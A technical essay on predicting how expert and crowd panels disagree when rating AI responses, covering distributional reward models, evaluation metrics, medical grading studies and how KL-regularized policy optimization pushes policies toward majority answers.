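| Prediction | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|
| Half 1s, half 5s | 0 | 0 |
| 20% on each rating | 0.8 | 0.27 |
| Half 2s, half 4s | 1 | 0.69 |
| All 3s | 2 | 0.69 |

The flat guess scores better than the prediction of 2s and 4s on both measures, although only the latter shows two opposed groups.

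Variance correlation is the correlation, across many items, between the predicted and actual variance of the votes. For a yes-or-no question, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of yes votes. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, give two examples of errors this metric doesn't detect. If the true shares on two items are 40% and 50% and a model predicts 10% and 20%, the correlation is perfect, but the model underestimates the disagreement on both. A prediction of 80% has the same variance as a true share of 20%, but it gets the majority answer wrong.

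They therefore also measure the average absolute gap between predicted and actual shares. This measure also has a limitation, because it ignores whether the predictions rank items correctly. If two items' true shares are 33% and 40%, predicting 40% and 33% gives a smaller average gap than predicting 15% and 40%, even though only the second prediction identifies which item is more divisive.

None of these measures uses the judges' identities, so a model can get a perfect score on all of them while swapping the preferences of two groups, as in Wu and Bodhwani's example of two equal groups.

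### Why accuracy does not measure spread

Accuracy is how often a model picks the response that people preferred. If seven of ten specialists prefer A, predictions of 51%, 70% and 99% for A have the same accuracy.

A model can score lower on accuracy because it matches the spread. If 70% of specialists choose A, a model that always chooses A agrees with a randomly chosen specialist 70% of the time, while a model that chooses A 70% of the time agrees only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Two randomly chosen specialists also agree with each other 58% of the time. So when an AI judge agrees with experts more often than they agree with each other, it has probably learned the typical verdict, but the result is not evidence that it has learned how verdicts vary.

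In practice too, the method that better predicts how much people disagree can be worse at predicting the majority label. Ni and colleagues had language models estimate human disagreement either by stating what percentage of people would choose a label, or by naming the most likely label ten times, with the frequency of each answer used as the prediction. Across 120 matched comparisons, stated percentages had the better variance correlation 95% of the time but were better at predicting the majority label only 28% of the time.

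### Finding the pairs that divide a panel

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could detect diverging pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They trained each model from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and held out 500 pairs from each dataset.

Each type of model needed its own score for divisiveness. For models with one reward per response, a smaller reward margin counted as more divisive. For Gaussian models, the team calculated

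$$|\mu_A - \mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)$$

and treated low values as divisive, after choosing $\lambda$ on 500 separate pairs. The rating classifier used its predicted probabilities of the extreme ratings.

| Reward model | Training labels | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | merged | 0.458 | 0.482 | 68.3% |
| Bradley–Terry | every judge's | 0.438 | 0.489 | 67.8% |
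| Single predicted rating | merged | – | 0.488 | 66.9% |
| Single predicted rating | every judge's | – | 0.481 | 67.5% |
| Original Gaussian | every judge's | 0.549 | 0.573 | 57.4% |
| Correlation-adjusted Gaussian | every judge's | 0.615 | 0.582 | 68.4% |
| Five-way rating classifier | every judge's | – | 0.648 | 65.9% |

With the margin as their only signal, the Bradley–Terry models did no better than chance at finding diverging pairs, even when trained on every judge's label. The classifier was the best at finding them, but it was slightly less accurate than the most accurate Bradley–Terry model.

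Their scores are slightly below 0.5, which means that margins tended to be larger on diverging pairs. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels gave its preferred response an average 79% chance of winning where no judge had rejected the majority's choice, 80% on diverging pairs, and 82% where judges had strong preferences on both sides. Training on every label lowered these figures to 67%, 66% and 69%, so the model became less confident on all three groups without learning which pairs were contested.

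Both models were least confident on pairs that most judges had called a tie. A small margin was therefore a better sign that the two responses were interchangeable than that the judges disagreed. If a large margin were counted as divisive instead, the Bradley–Terry model trained on every label would have an AUROC of 0.562 on MultiPref, slightly better than the original Gaussian model's 0.549.

Some of the differences in the table are too small to interpret. With about 180 diverging pairs among 500, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.03. The two Gaussian models are therefore indistinguishable on HelpSteer2, and the classifier's lead over them is only suggestive. Panels of three to five people also misclassify some pairs by chance, which lowers the best score a model could reach.

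### What a score of 0.65 means for one pair

Given one diverging pair and one non-diverging pair, the classifier identifies the diverging one about 65% of the time. Developers usually have to decide whether a single pair is divisive, without a second pair to compare it with.

About 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Suppose the classifier's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for diverging pairs and one for the rest, with an AUROC of 0.65. If the developer flags the 24% of pairs with the highest scores, about 38% of the flagged pairs will diverge, compared with 24% if pairs were flagged at random. Most flags are still false alarms, and the developer misses about 62% of the diverging pairs. To catch 90% of the diverging pairs, the developer would have to flag about 80% of the dataset.

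The classifier may be more useful for finding extreme examples. Zhang and colleagues ran it on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and read the 50 prompts it scored as most divisive. In 42% of them, some models complied and others refused, and another 16% were underspecified. These are plausible causes of disagreement, though the team did not report how common they were among the other prompts.

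### Matching the distribution of ratings

AUROC tests a ranking but does not check the predicted distribution. Wang and colleagues compared the distributions from their diffusion reward model with the individual ratings from HelpSteer2's contractors, numbered here from 0 to 4. They also tested three simple alternatives. The first gives every response the overall distribution of ratings, the second gives every response the same bell curve, and the third predicts a single score for each response. L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual share of each rating. Lower values are better throughout.

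| Scale | Prediction | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
| | Fixed distribution | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
| | Fixed bell curve | 1.032 | 0.254 | 1.054 |
| | Single score | 1.032 | 0.254 | 1.407 |
| Correctness | Diffusion model | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| | Fixed distribution | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |
| | Fixed bell curve | 1.024 | 0.252 | 1.052 |
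| | Single score | 0.995 | 0.415 | 1.386 |

(Two of the single score's helpfulness figures are identical to the bell curve's, which may be a copying error.)

On helpfulness, the diffusion model did best on all three measures. On correctness, it had the lowest Wasserstein distance, but the fixed distribution, which is the same for every response, did better on the other two measures.

Wasserstein distance may overstate how well the model predicts disagreement. A model that can tell good responses from bad ones puts its predictions nearer the right end of the scale, which reduces the distance even if the width and shape are wrong. Jensen–Shannon divergence and L1 distance don't account for how far apart ratings are on the scale. A better control would use the same spread for every response, centred on that response's predicted average. Without it, the table can't show how much of the improvement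 comes from predicting disagreement and how much from predicting quality.

As with reward ensembles, small panels keep even a perfect model's measured error well above zero. Suppose contractors overall would split evenly between ratings of 0 and 4 on a response, but only three rate it. Three ratings can't split evenly, so even the correct prediction will be an average Wasserstein distance of 1.0 from them. Nobody has estimated this minimum for the whole dataset, so it is hard to say how good 0.80 is.

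The team also counted peaks in the model's predictions. They rounded its samples to the rating scale and recorded several peaks whenever the samples fell into separate regions. For helpfulness, the model produced several peaks on 37.6% of responses whose human ratings were at most one point apart, 55.5% of those whose ratings were at least two points apart, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. The figures for correctness were almost the same.

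The trend is real, but the learned distribution also had several peaks for more than a third of the responses that people agreed about. Across the dataset, 43% of responses had helpfulness ratings at least two points apart. If the test responses had the same mix, seeing several peaks would raise the chance of such a gap only from 43% to 53%. As a yes-or-no detector, the peak count has an AUROC of 0.59 for wide gaps and 0.63 for separating polarised responses from those with ratings at most a point apart. The much simpler distributional models that Zhang and colleagues tested scored similarly, though their task involved pairs.

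The match is hard to judge partly because a few ratings are weak evidence of how opinion is distributed. Wang and colleagues found separated clusters in the helpfulness ratings of 28% of responses and took them as evidence of structured disagreement. But if all judges drew their ratings from one distribution with a single peak (10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% on the five ratings), three ratings would still leave an empty value between two occupied ones 40% of the time. Some of the apparent clusters could therefore be due to chance.

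The diffusion model's spread also includes uncertainty from gaps in what the model has learned. When the team used it to choose among candidate answers to maths problems, its accuracy was 50.8%. Accuracy rose to 57.0% after they dropped the 30% of problems on which its samples were least decisive. Maths problems have one right answer, so the spread on them does not represent differences in human taste.

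### Language models as judges

Developers often ask a general-purpose language model to judge responses instead of training a reward model. Such judges can pick a winner about as often when people disagree as when they agree. Zhang and colleagues found that a language model given a standard judging prompt picked a winner on 73.8% of MultiPref's diverging pairs and 73.1% of its high-agreement pairs. On HelpSteer2, it did so somewhat less often for diverging pairs (57.3%) than for high-agreement pairs (64.6%).

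Ni and colleagues gave language models the annotation guidelines and explicitly asked them to predict disagreement, which the prompt described above did not mention. They used HelpSteer2 preferences, hate speech labels and three kinds of emotion label, none of which came from panels of professional experts. For each task they drew 1,000 random items and 200 contested ones, on which at least two people had dissented and the minority made up between a third and a half of the panel.

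They compared three approaches: conventional models that answered directly, conventional models that reasoned step by step first, and a group made up of DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models from the same series. DeepSeek trained R1 by reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a computer can check, such as maths and code. The table gives results on HelpSteer2, averaged over five model sizes, with no examples in the prompt. It also includes ModernBERT, a small model that the team trained directly on human vote shares.

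| Model | Variance correlation, random items | Average gap in vote share, random items | Average gap, contested items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, direct answer | 0.143 | 0.254 | 0.272 |
| Conventional, step by step | 0.177 | 0.250 | 0.202 |
| DeepSeek-R1 series | 0.136 | 0.247 | 0.240 |
| ModernBERT | 0.003 | 0.269 | 0.094 |

A correlation of 0.177 means that the predictions account for about 3% of the differences in variance between items. Sampling error in small panels lowers this figure, but the models were clearly poor at predicting which preferences would be contested. They did much better on hate speech, with average correlations of 0.36 to 0.37.

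On contested items across all the tasks, the R1 series came closer to the human vote shares than conventional models did in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. On random items, where people mostly agreed, it came closer in 62%, and its variance correlation did not differ significantly from theirs. So the R1 series did worse only on items that divided people. Making it reason for longer brought little improvement.

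To find out why, Ni and colleagues read 40 cases on which DeepSeek-R1 and its conventional counterpart gave different predictions. In 85% of them, R1's reasoning focused on the written guidelines and relied on the assumption that everyone would apply them the same way, while the conventional model's output discussed how people's backgrounds might differ. Training on problems with one correct answer could well encourage that assumption. The assumption would also explain the better results on random items, since it is correct when people agree.

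Reasoning itself does not seem to be the problem, because it helped the conventional models. When the prompt contained no examples, the R1 series also did better on four of the five sets of contested items than conventional models that answered directly. The four smaller R1 models learned by imitating R1's outputs, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of training on checkable answers. These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

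The contested items are also easy for a model that has learned nothing. Every vote share lies between 33% and 67%, so always predicting 50% is never wrong by more than 17 percentage points, which is a smaller error than every language model average in the table. ModernBERT's gap of 0.094 is about what this constant prediction would score on panels that split 3 to 2, and its near-zero variance correlation suggests that it was doing something similar.

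### Specialists grading retinal images

No published study appears to have tested a distributional reward model or a reward ensemble against a panel of only professional experts. Each panel of four in MultiPref includes two experts, by the dataset's own definition, but Zhang and colleagues pool the experts' votes with the crowdworkers' in their detection scores. When a panel splits 2 to 2, the experts may disagree with each other or both disagree with the crowdworkers.

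The strongest evidence on specialists comes from older work on diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease whose severity doctors grade from photographs on a five-point scale. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) trained models to find the images on which doctors would disagree, so that those patients could get a second opinion.

They compared two approaches. One trains a classifier to predict the distribution of grades and then calculates disagreement from it, using the probability that two random grades differ:

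$$U = 1 - \sum_l p_l^2$$

One approach trains a model to predict disagreement directly. This model had an AUROC of 0.781, compared with 0.734 for a standard classifier and 0.766 for an improved one.

Raghu and colleagues also proved that computing disagreement from a classifier's predictions overestimates it when doctors can see information that the model can't. In the earlier example, every specialist notices a subtle mistake that the model can't detect. The classifier predicts a 50–50 split for every answer, which gives $U = 0.5$. A model trained on the disagreement itself learns the correct value, 0, because no panel was ever divided. The same approach should work for reward models. Developers who want to detect divided panels could train a separate output on disagreement instead of computing it from the predicted distribution.

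In a second test, specialists in the disease had graded each image, typically more than ten times, and three doctors had discussed it until they agreed on a final grade. Raghu and colleagues ranked the images by how far the individual grades strayed from the agreed one. The direct models' rankings had a correlation of 0.67 to 0.68 with this ranking, about as good as a ranking from five doctors' grades (0.68). However, the test measures distance from a consensus, so an image would rank high if all the individual doctors gave it the same wrong grade, even though they hadn't disagreed.

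*Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) trained a network with a separate output for each of 30 ophthalmologists and one more for all the remaining doctors. A network trained on the doctors' average opinion had an error of 23.8% against a consensus of three retina specialists. Averaging the separate outputs reduced the error to 21.9%, and learning how much weight to give each doctor reduced it to 20.6%. Keeping track of who gave each grade therefore made the network more accurate, but the study did not test whether the 31 outputs disagreed with each other as the doctors did.

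Guan and colleagues also report that two doctors gave the same image different grades 44.6% of the time, and that a doctor who saw the same image again gave it a different grade 29.3% of the time. By this rough comparison, about two thirds of the disagreement between doctors would occur even if they had no lasting differences of opinion, so a model that reproduced the full spread of grades would mostly be reproducing individual doctors' inconsistency.

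### Physicians judging AI answers

Assessing an AI system's advice is a less structured task than grading a photograph. Borgohain and Mariathas made the one direct attempt to predict physicians' disagreement over such advice, testing simple predictors on the HealthBench verdicts, and had little success. A model that used features such as answer length and the wording of the criterion had an AUROC of 0.58. Models that used a numerical representation of the whole text scored between 0.48 and 0.49, no better than chance.

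Answer quality predicted disagreement better, with an AUROC of 0.69. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split over borderline ones. But the measure of quality was the share of physicians who passed the answer, so the relationship is partly automatic because quality and disagreement were calculated from the same votes.

Disagreement over medical text may still be predictable despite these results. Borgohain and Mariathas fitted simple regressions to fixed features, whereas Raghu and colleagues trained neural networks on a large set of images. Nobody has fine-tuned a reward model for the HealthBench task. The data also limit the possible score, because 94% of cases had only two physicians. Suppose physicians in general split evenly on 45% of cases and agree completely on the rest. Two physicians would then disagree on 22.5% of all cases, which matches the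 real rate. Even a model that identified every contested case would have an AUROC of only about 0.85, because the two physicians would agree on half of those cases.

Other studies compare physicians with language models acting as judges. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), the best judge on one set of cases agreed with physicians' scores 82% of the time, while physicians agreed with each other 77% of the time. No single model matched the physicians' level of agreement on all five tasks. A judge can exceed that level without predicting the spread, as the 7-to-3 panel shows.

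*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that language models understate physicians' disagreement. In the study, 149 practising US physicians compared four AI systems' answers to questions in their own specialties. Physicians who judged the same pair of answers agreed 74% to 77% of the time, depending on the criterion. When language models judged the same comparisons, the winning margins between systems were generally larger. One would expect this if the models always returned the majority verdict. If 60% of physicians preferred one system's answer to every question, a model that did so would choose that system every time.

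Pooling the language models into a jury did not solve the problem. The jury's ranking of the four systems had an average correlation of −0.07 with the physicians' ranking. These results cover whole systems, so they do not show whether a judge can predict which individual questions will divide physicians.

Physician preference data suitable for such a test now exist, but each dataset has a drawback. Feng and colleagues released 1,156 comparisons on 620 questions, so most pairs of answers have too few votes to estimate a vote share. *ClinAlign* (2026) describes 7,034 pairs of medical answers, each judged by three physicians, but merges the verdicts into a majority label. It also reports that physicians agreed with each other more than with the ordinary users who had originally judged the answers. Results from crowdworkers may therefore be a poor guide to how often physicians disagree and what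 they disagree about.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* has the largest panels, with ten physicians each. Ten votes give only a rough vote share for any one answer, but the 1,000 answers in the core set would be enough to tell whether a model's predicted shares are better than guessing the same share for every answer. The physicians judged whether each answer was correct rather than choosing between two answers, so a reward model would first have to learn to predict those verdicts.

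## How ordinary policy optimization discards the spread

Even if a reward model predicted every panel's split exactly, the policy trained on it could still give the majority's answer almost every time. One reason is that the usual training objective uses only the average of each score distribution. The other is that training with a typical KL penalty turns a modest reward margin into near-certainty, even when the reward model outputs a single, perfectly accurate score.

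### Expected reward uses only the mean

Suppose a distributional reward model gives each response $y$ a distribution of scores $R$ with mean $\mu(x,y)$. The policy's expected reward averages over both responses and scores:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[R \mid x,y\big]\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\mu(x,y)\big]$$

Replacing each reward distribution with its mean leaves the expected reward unchanged. The KL penalty doesn't depend on the reward, so it doesn't change either. Drawing a random score from the distribution at each step would add noise to training but push the policy in the same direction on average.

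An answer that five specialists rate 1 and five rate 5 thus receives the same reward as one that all ten rate 3. If all ten rated the second answer 2.9 instead, training would favour the divisive answer. For variance to affect training, a developer has to change the objective, for example by subtracting a penalty for variance.

Averaging the scores of a reward ensemble also discards the spread, and it can even reverse the majority preference. Pairwise calibration constrains which answer each model prefers, but not by how much. Suppose experts prefer A to B by 7 to 3. Models with 70% of the weight score A one point above B, and the rest score B three points above A. The ensemble predicts the vote exactly, but its average score favours B by 0.2 points.

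A predicted variance can affect the policy indirectly, because fitting it changes the fitted means. For a Gaussian reward model to predict a 70% vote share for A when both standard deviations are 0.5, the means must be 0.37 apart. If A's standard deviation is 2, they must be 1.08 apart. Policy optimization uses only the gap between the means, so the same vote pushes the policy harder towards A when the reward model predicts more disagreement about A. The arbitrary scale of a Gaussian model also matters, because multiplying its means and standard deviations by ten has the same effect on the policy as dividing $\beta$ by ten.

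### A policy trained on the diffusion model's average

Wang and colleagues used their diffusion reward model to train a policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. For each response, they drew 32 samples of 19 attribute scores, averaged over the samples and then over the attributes, and gave PPO the resulting single number.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model on 62,880 prompts. For comparison, they trained the same model with two ordinary reward models: FsfairX, which supplied the diffusion model's text encoder, and ArmoRM. GPT-4.1 judged the results on two chatbot benchmarks.

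| Policy | Arena-Hard v2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.0 | 59.4 |
| Trained with ArmoRM | 1.0 | 71.5 |
| Trained with FsfairX | 1.3 | 73.6 |
| Trained with the diffusion model | 2.0 | 74.8 |

The diffusion model produced the best policy on both benchmarks, though its lead over FsfairX is small and the results have no margins of error. Since PPO never received the distribution's width or peaks, the gain can only come from a more useful average score. Learning a full distribution may well improve its mean, but neither benchmark tests whether the policy's answers reflect disagreement.

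### The best policy under a KL penalty

The second way to lose the split does not involve distributions. For one prompt, the usual objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Define a candidate policy

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference model:

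$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. The constant $Z$ also cancels from the ratio of any two responses:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

A reward model trained on vote shares has a best margin of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Putting that into the ratio turns the exponential into $\big(\frac{p}{1-p}\big)^{1/\beta}$. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state the result as

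$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p(y)^{1/\beta}$$

where $p(y)$ is the share of people who prefer $y$. DPO has the same optimum, so training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

If the starting policy gives A and B equally often, the 7-to-3 vote produces a policy that gives A 70% of the time when $\beta = 1$. When $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of A over B are $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800 to 1, so the policy gives A 99.98% of the time. The table shows how often the policy gives A for several vote splits.

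| Vote for A | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% | almost 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 98.8% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose a $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the vote shares to a power between 10 and 100. In that range, a policy behaves almost the same after a 7-to-3 vote as after a 9-to-1 vote, even if the reward model separates the two perfectly.

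### Whether the penalty causes the collapse

This loss of diversity is worse without a KL penalty, so Slocum and colleagues are a little misleading when they blame the penalty for it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observed that maximizing reward alone collapses a language model's output distribution. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that without the penalty, even a 51% to 49% preference leads the policy to give only the majority's answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces the collapse to the expected-reward objective itself.

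The penalty works against that pressure, but at the usual strengths it is too weak to preserve a split. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, because every response that the starting model could give keeps some probability. The theorem holds even if answer B keeps a probability of only 0.02%. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) agrees on the mathematics but defines collapse more strictly, counting a policy as diverse only if all high-reward responses have a high probability.

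### The starting policy also has a vote

Setting $\beta$ to 1 reproduces the panel's split only if the starting policy is evenly divided. Suppose the starting policy recommends repeating the test (B) 80% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy recommends A only 37% of the time, although 70% of the specialists prefer it. With $\beta = 0.1$, it recommends A 99.9% of the time. A $\beta$ of 0.38 would match the panel, but no single value works for every prompt because the starting split varies.

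When the panel splits 5 to 5, the two responses receive equal rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that equal rewards preserve the original ratio between two responses at any $\beta$. A policy that started at 20% A and 80% B would stay there, whether the specialists found the answers interchangeable or dangerous.

Xiao and colleagues generated two responses to each prompt and calculated how the starting model divided its probability between them. Very often, one response had nearly all of it, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suggest that differences in length may be responsible, since every extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1. If each token had a probability of 0.5, a response ten tokens longer would be about a thousand times less likely.

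This comparison exaggerates the problem for a clinician, who cares about the recommendation and not the wording. Thousands of texts can recommend starting the drug. If they all have the same score, the formula for $\pi^*$ applies to their combined probability, and a model can split its probability evenly between two recommendations while assigning very different probabilities to any two texts.

### What the calculation assumes

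The calculation for the clinical pair assumes only two outcomes, Bradley–Terry rewards that fit the vote, and training that reaches the optimum. Real training often stops well before the optimum, which leaves the policy closer to where it started. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early can reduce the bias but can't eliminate it, because the policy is still moving towards the wrong target.

With many responses, the exact result requires a stronger assumption, which is that people's preferences fit the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry to choices among more than two options. Slocum and colleagues show that the formula then still holds, with $p(y)$ now the share of people who like $y$ best.

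This assumption fails for the earlier three-answer panel, because no set of scores fits its votes. Starting from equal probabilities with $\beta = 1$, the best-fitting scores produce a policy that gives A 38% of the time, B 33% and C 29%, which happens to be close to the specialists' first choices (40%, 30% and 30%). With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy gives A about 75% of the time and C about 5%, even though six of the ten specialists prefer C to A.

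At a small $\beta$, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring texts, whatever they recommend, so differences in presentation can outweigh the recommendation. Suppose the starting policy recommends A and B equally often, and A wins 7 to 3 when both answers are equally well presented. Every text recommending A scores 0.85 points above the plain texts recommending B, but half of the texts recommending B are laid out so well that they score 1.5 points above the plain ones. At $\beta = 0.1$, the trained policy recommends A only 0.3% of the time, because training has amplified the preference for good layout.

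A policy that must stay near its starting point can also serve people badly on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* describes the single reward fitted to a mixed population as that of a "mythical" user, who may resemble nobody. The limit on average utility lost under Borda count holds only when the policy can move freely. Otherwise, the worst-case loss can grow exponentially with $\eta$, which measures how reliably people choose what they value more. That loss has no bound if the developer samples the two responses in each pair in a correlated way. Typical losses could be much smaller.

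### When the majority should win

Concentrating on the majority's answer is right if the minority votes are mistakes. Suppose either A or B is correct, both are equally likely beforehand, and each specialist independently picks the correct one 70% of the time. After a 7-to-3 vote for A, the odds in favour of A are $(7/3)^4$, so a policy that always gives A is right 97% of the time. A policy that chooses answers in proportion to the votes is right only 69% of the time.

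Slocum and colleagues make a similar point about HH-RLHF, where raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons and much of the disagreement may be random. They suggest overweighting the majority could remove some of this noise. But the exponent $1/\beta$ applies equally to settled minority views and rating mistakes.

The optimal policy also isn't always narrower than the human distribution. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that this depends on the reward, the reference model and the distribution used for comparison. If the starting policy favours B by 80% to 20%, a $\beta$ of 0.61 turns the 7-to-3 vote into an even split, which is more varied than the panel's votes. But at the values of $\beta$ that developers typically use, this happens only when the reward margin is very small or the starting policy is very lopsided.

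Skobelev and colleagues measure diversity by how often two independent responses match. For specialists who split 7 to 3, the rate is 58%. If the policy starts with both answers equally likely and $\beta = 0.1$, two of its responses after training would match 99.96% of the time. Skobelev and colleagues separate the excess into estimation error, which more data can reduce, and a part caused by the objective, which can remain however much data developers collect. Votes from thousands of specialists would make the 70% estimate more precise, but the trained policy would still give the majority answer 99.98% of the time.

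In their own experiments, they fine-tune language models directly on individual people's answers to three large public surveys, without reward optimization. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models were too repetitive on every survey, with a typical match rate 1.6 to 2.9 times the human rate. With the most training data, every model's typical match rate was 0.99 to 1.02 times the human rate. The respondents were members of the public choosing from listed options, so it is unclear how well such fine-tuning would work for specialists' free-text advice.

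Finally, a user may want only the best answer. Xiao and colleagues ask for policies to match people's preferences only on prompts that have no single correct answer. Even on those prompts, matching the vote share does not show an individual user the disagreement. If a policy recommends the drug to 70% of clinicians and another test to 30%, each clinician sees one recommendation and may never learn that specialists are divided. A single response explaining both options could be more useful, but ordinary training will favour it only if it scores well.

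### Separating diversity from the starting policy

Several fixes keep a single reward per response and change the penalty. One partial fix is to reverse the KL divergence so that it measures the distance from the reference model to the policy. With an even start and $\beta = 0.1$, the formula that GX-Chen and colleagues derive for this case gives A a 94% share after the 7-to-3 vote. That is much less extreme than 99.98%, but it still overstates the majority, and a 5-to-5 vote still leaves the starting ratio unchanged.

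Slocum and colleagues start from the fact that the standard penalty does two jobs at once:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta H(\pi) + \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

The first term rewards entropy, $H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. The second rewards responses to which the reference model assigns high probability. Because both terms have the same weight, a developer can't encourage variety without also pulling the policy towards the reference model.

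Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy term its own weight, $\alpha$. The optimum for two outcomes becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p(y)^{1/\alpha}$$

Setting $\alpha = \beta$ recovers the standard result. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a starting policy split evenly between A and B ends with exactly 70% on A. If the starting policy puts 80% on B and 20% on A, A still ends with 67%, because the formula raises the starting ratio to the power of 0.1.

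The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ acts like a temperature for whole responses. Ordinary temperature scaling flattens the probabilities of each token separately, so a long response has many chances to go wrong. Soft Preference Learning flattens the distribution over complete responses without changing their ranking, so the best responses remain the most likely.

In the first experiment, Slocum and colleagues used HH-RLHF to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a DPO-style version of their method. They kept $\beta$ at 0.1 and varied $\alpha/\beta$ from 1 to 11. To measure diversity, they generated 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and compared them by text-embedding similarity and by an AI judge's ratings of their logic and content. They measured quality in three ways, including a chatbot benchmark and a separate reward model's score.

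Their method offered a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature scaling on all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure. On six of the nine, it also beat DPO with three other sampling methods. Quality still fell as diversity rose, and the best results came from settings between standard training and $\alpha = 1$.

A second experiment used mathematics problems, with up to 128 attempts at each. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where the most likely approach usually worked. On hard grade-school problems, the new method solved 10% more than DPO with 128 attempts, and matched DPO's result with only 84. In a third experiment, on two multiple-choice benchmarks, higher values of $\alpha/\beta$ made the model's confidence match its accuracy more closely.

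These experiments show that the method produces useful variety, but they don't compare the policy's answers with a panel's vote shares. A model can vary the names in a story or the steps in a proof without representing the view of the three specialists who wanted another test.

### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues tried to make the policy match the reward model exactly, so that $\pi(y) = e^{r(y)}/\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}$. If there are only two answers, A and B, and A's reward is 0.85 higher, the matching policy chooses A 70% of the time, whatever the starting policy.

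To find a suitable regularizer, they add an unknown function $R(\pi)$ to the reward and work out what it must be. At the optimum, every response has to satisfy

$$r(y) + R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi) + \lambda = 0$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. If the policy matches the reward model, $r(y)$ equals $\log\pi(y)$ plus a constant. Substituting this gives $(\pi R)' = -\log\pi + \text{constant}$, and integrating gives

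$$R(\pi) = -\log\pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The two constants do not change the optimum. The average of $-\log\pi$ is the entropy, so the method maximizes expected reward plus entropy. This is Soft Preference Learning with an entropy weight of $\alpha = 1$ and no reference term.

Without the reference model, the policy often failed to produce natural sentences. When Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-1.3B, a small language model, this way, its perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard training. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and even if each gets a low reward, there are so many that together they can have a large share of the total probability.

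Their solution applies the entropy term only to responses that have at least a certain probability under the reference model. Less likely responses get the ordinary KL penalty, which keeps them rare. They tested it on HH-RLHF by generating pairs of responses and measuring the KL divergence between the policy's relative preference for the two and the reward model's. The average fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

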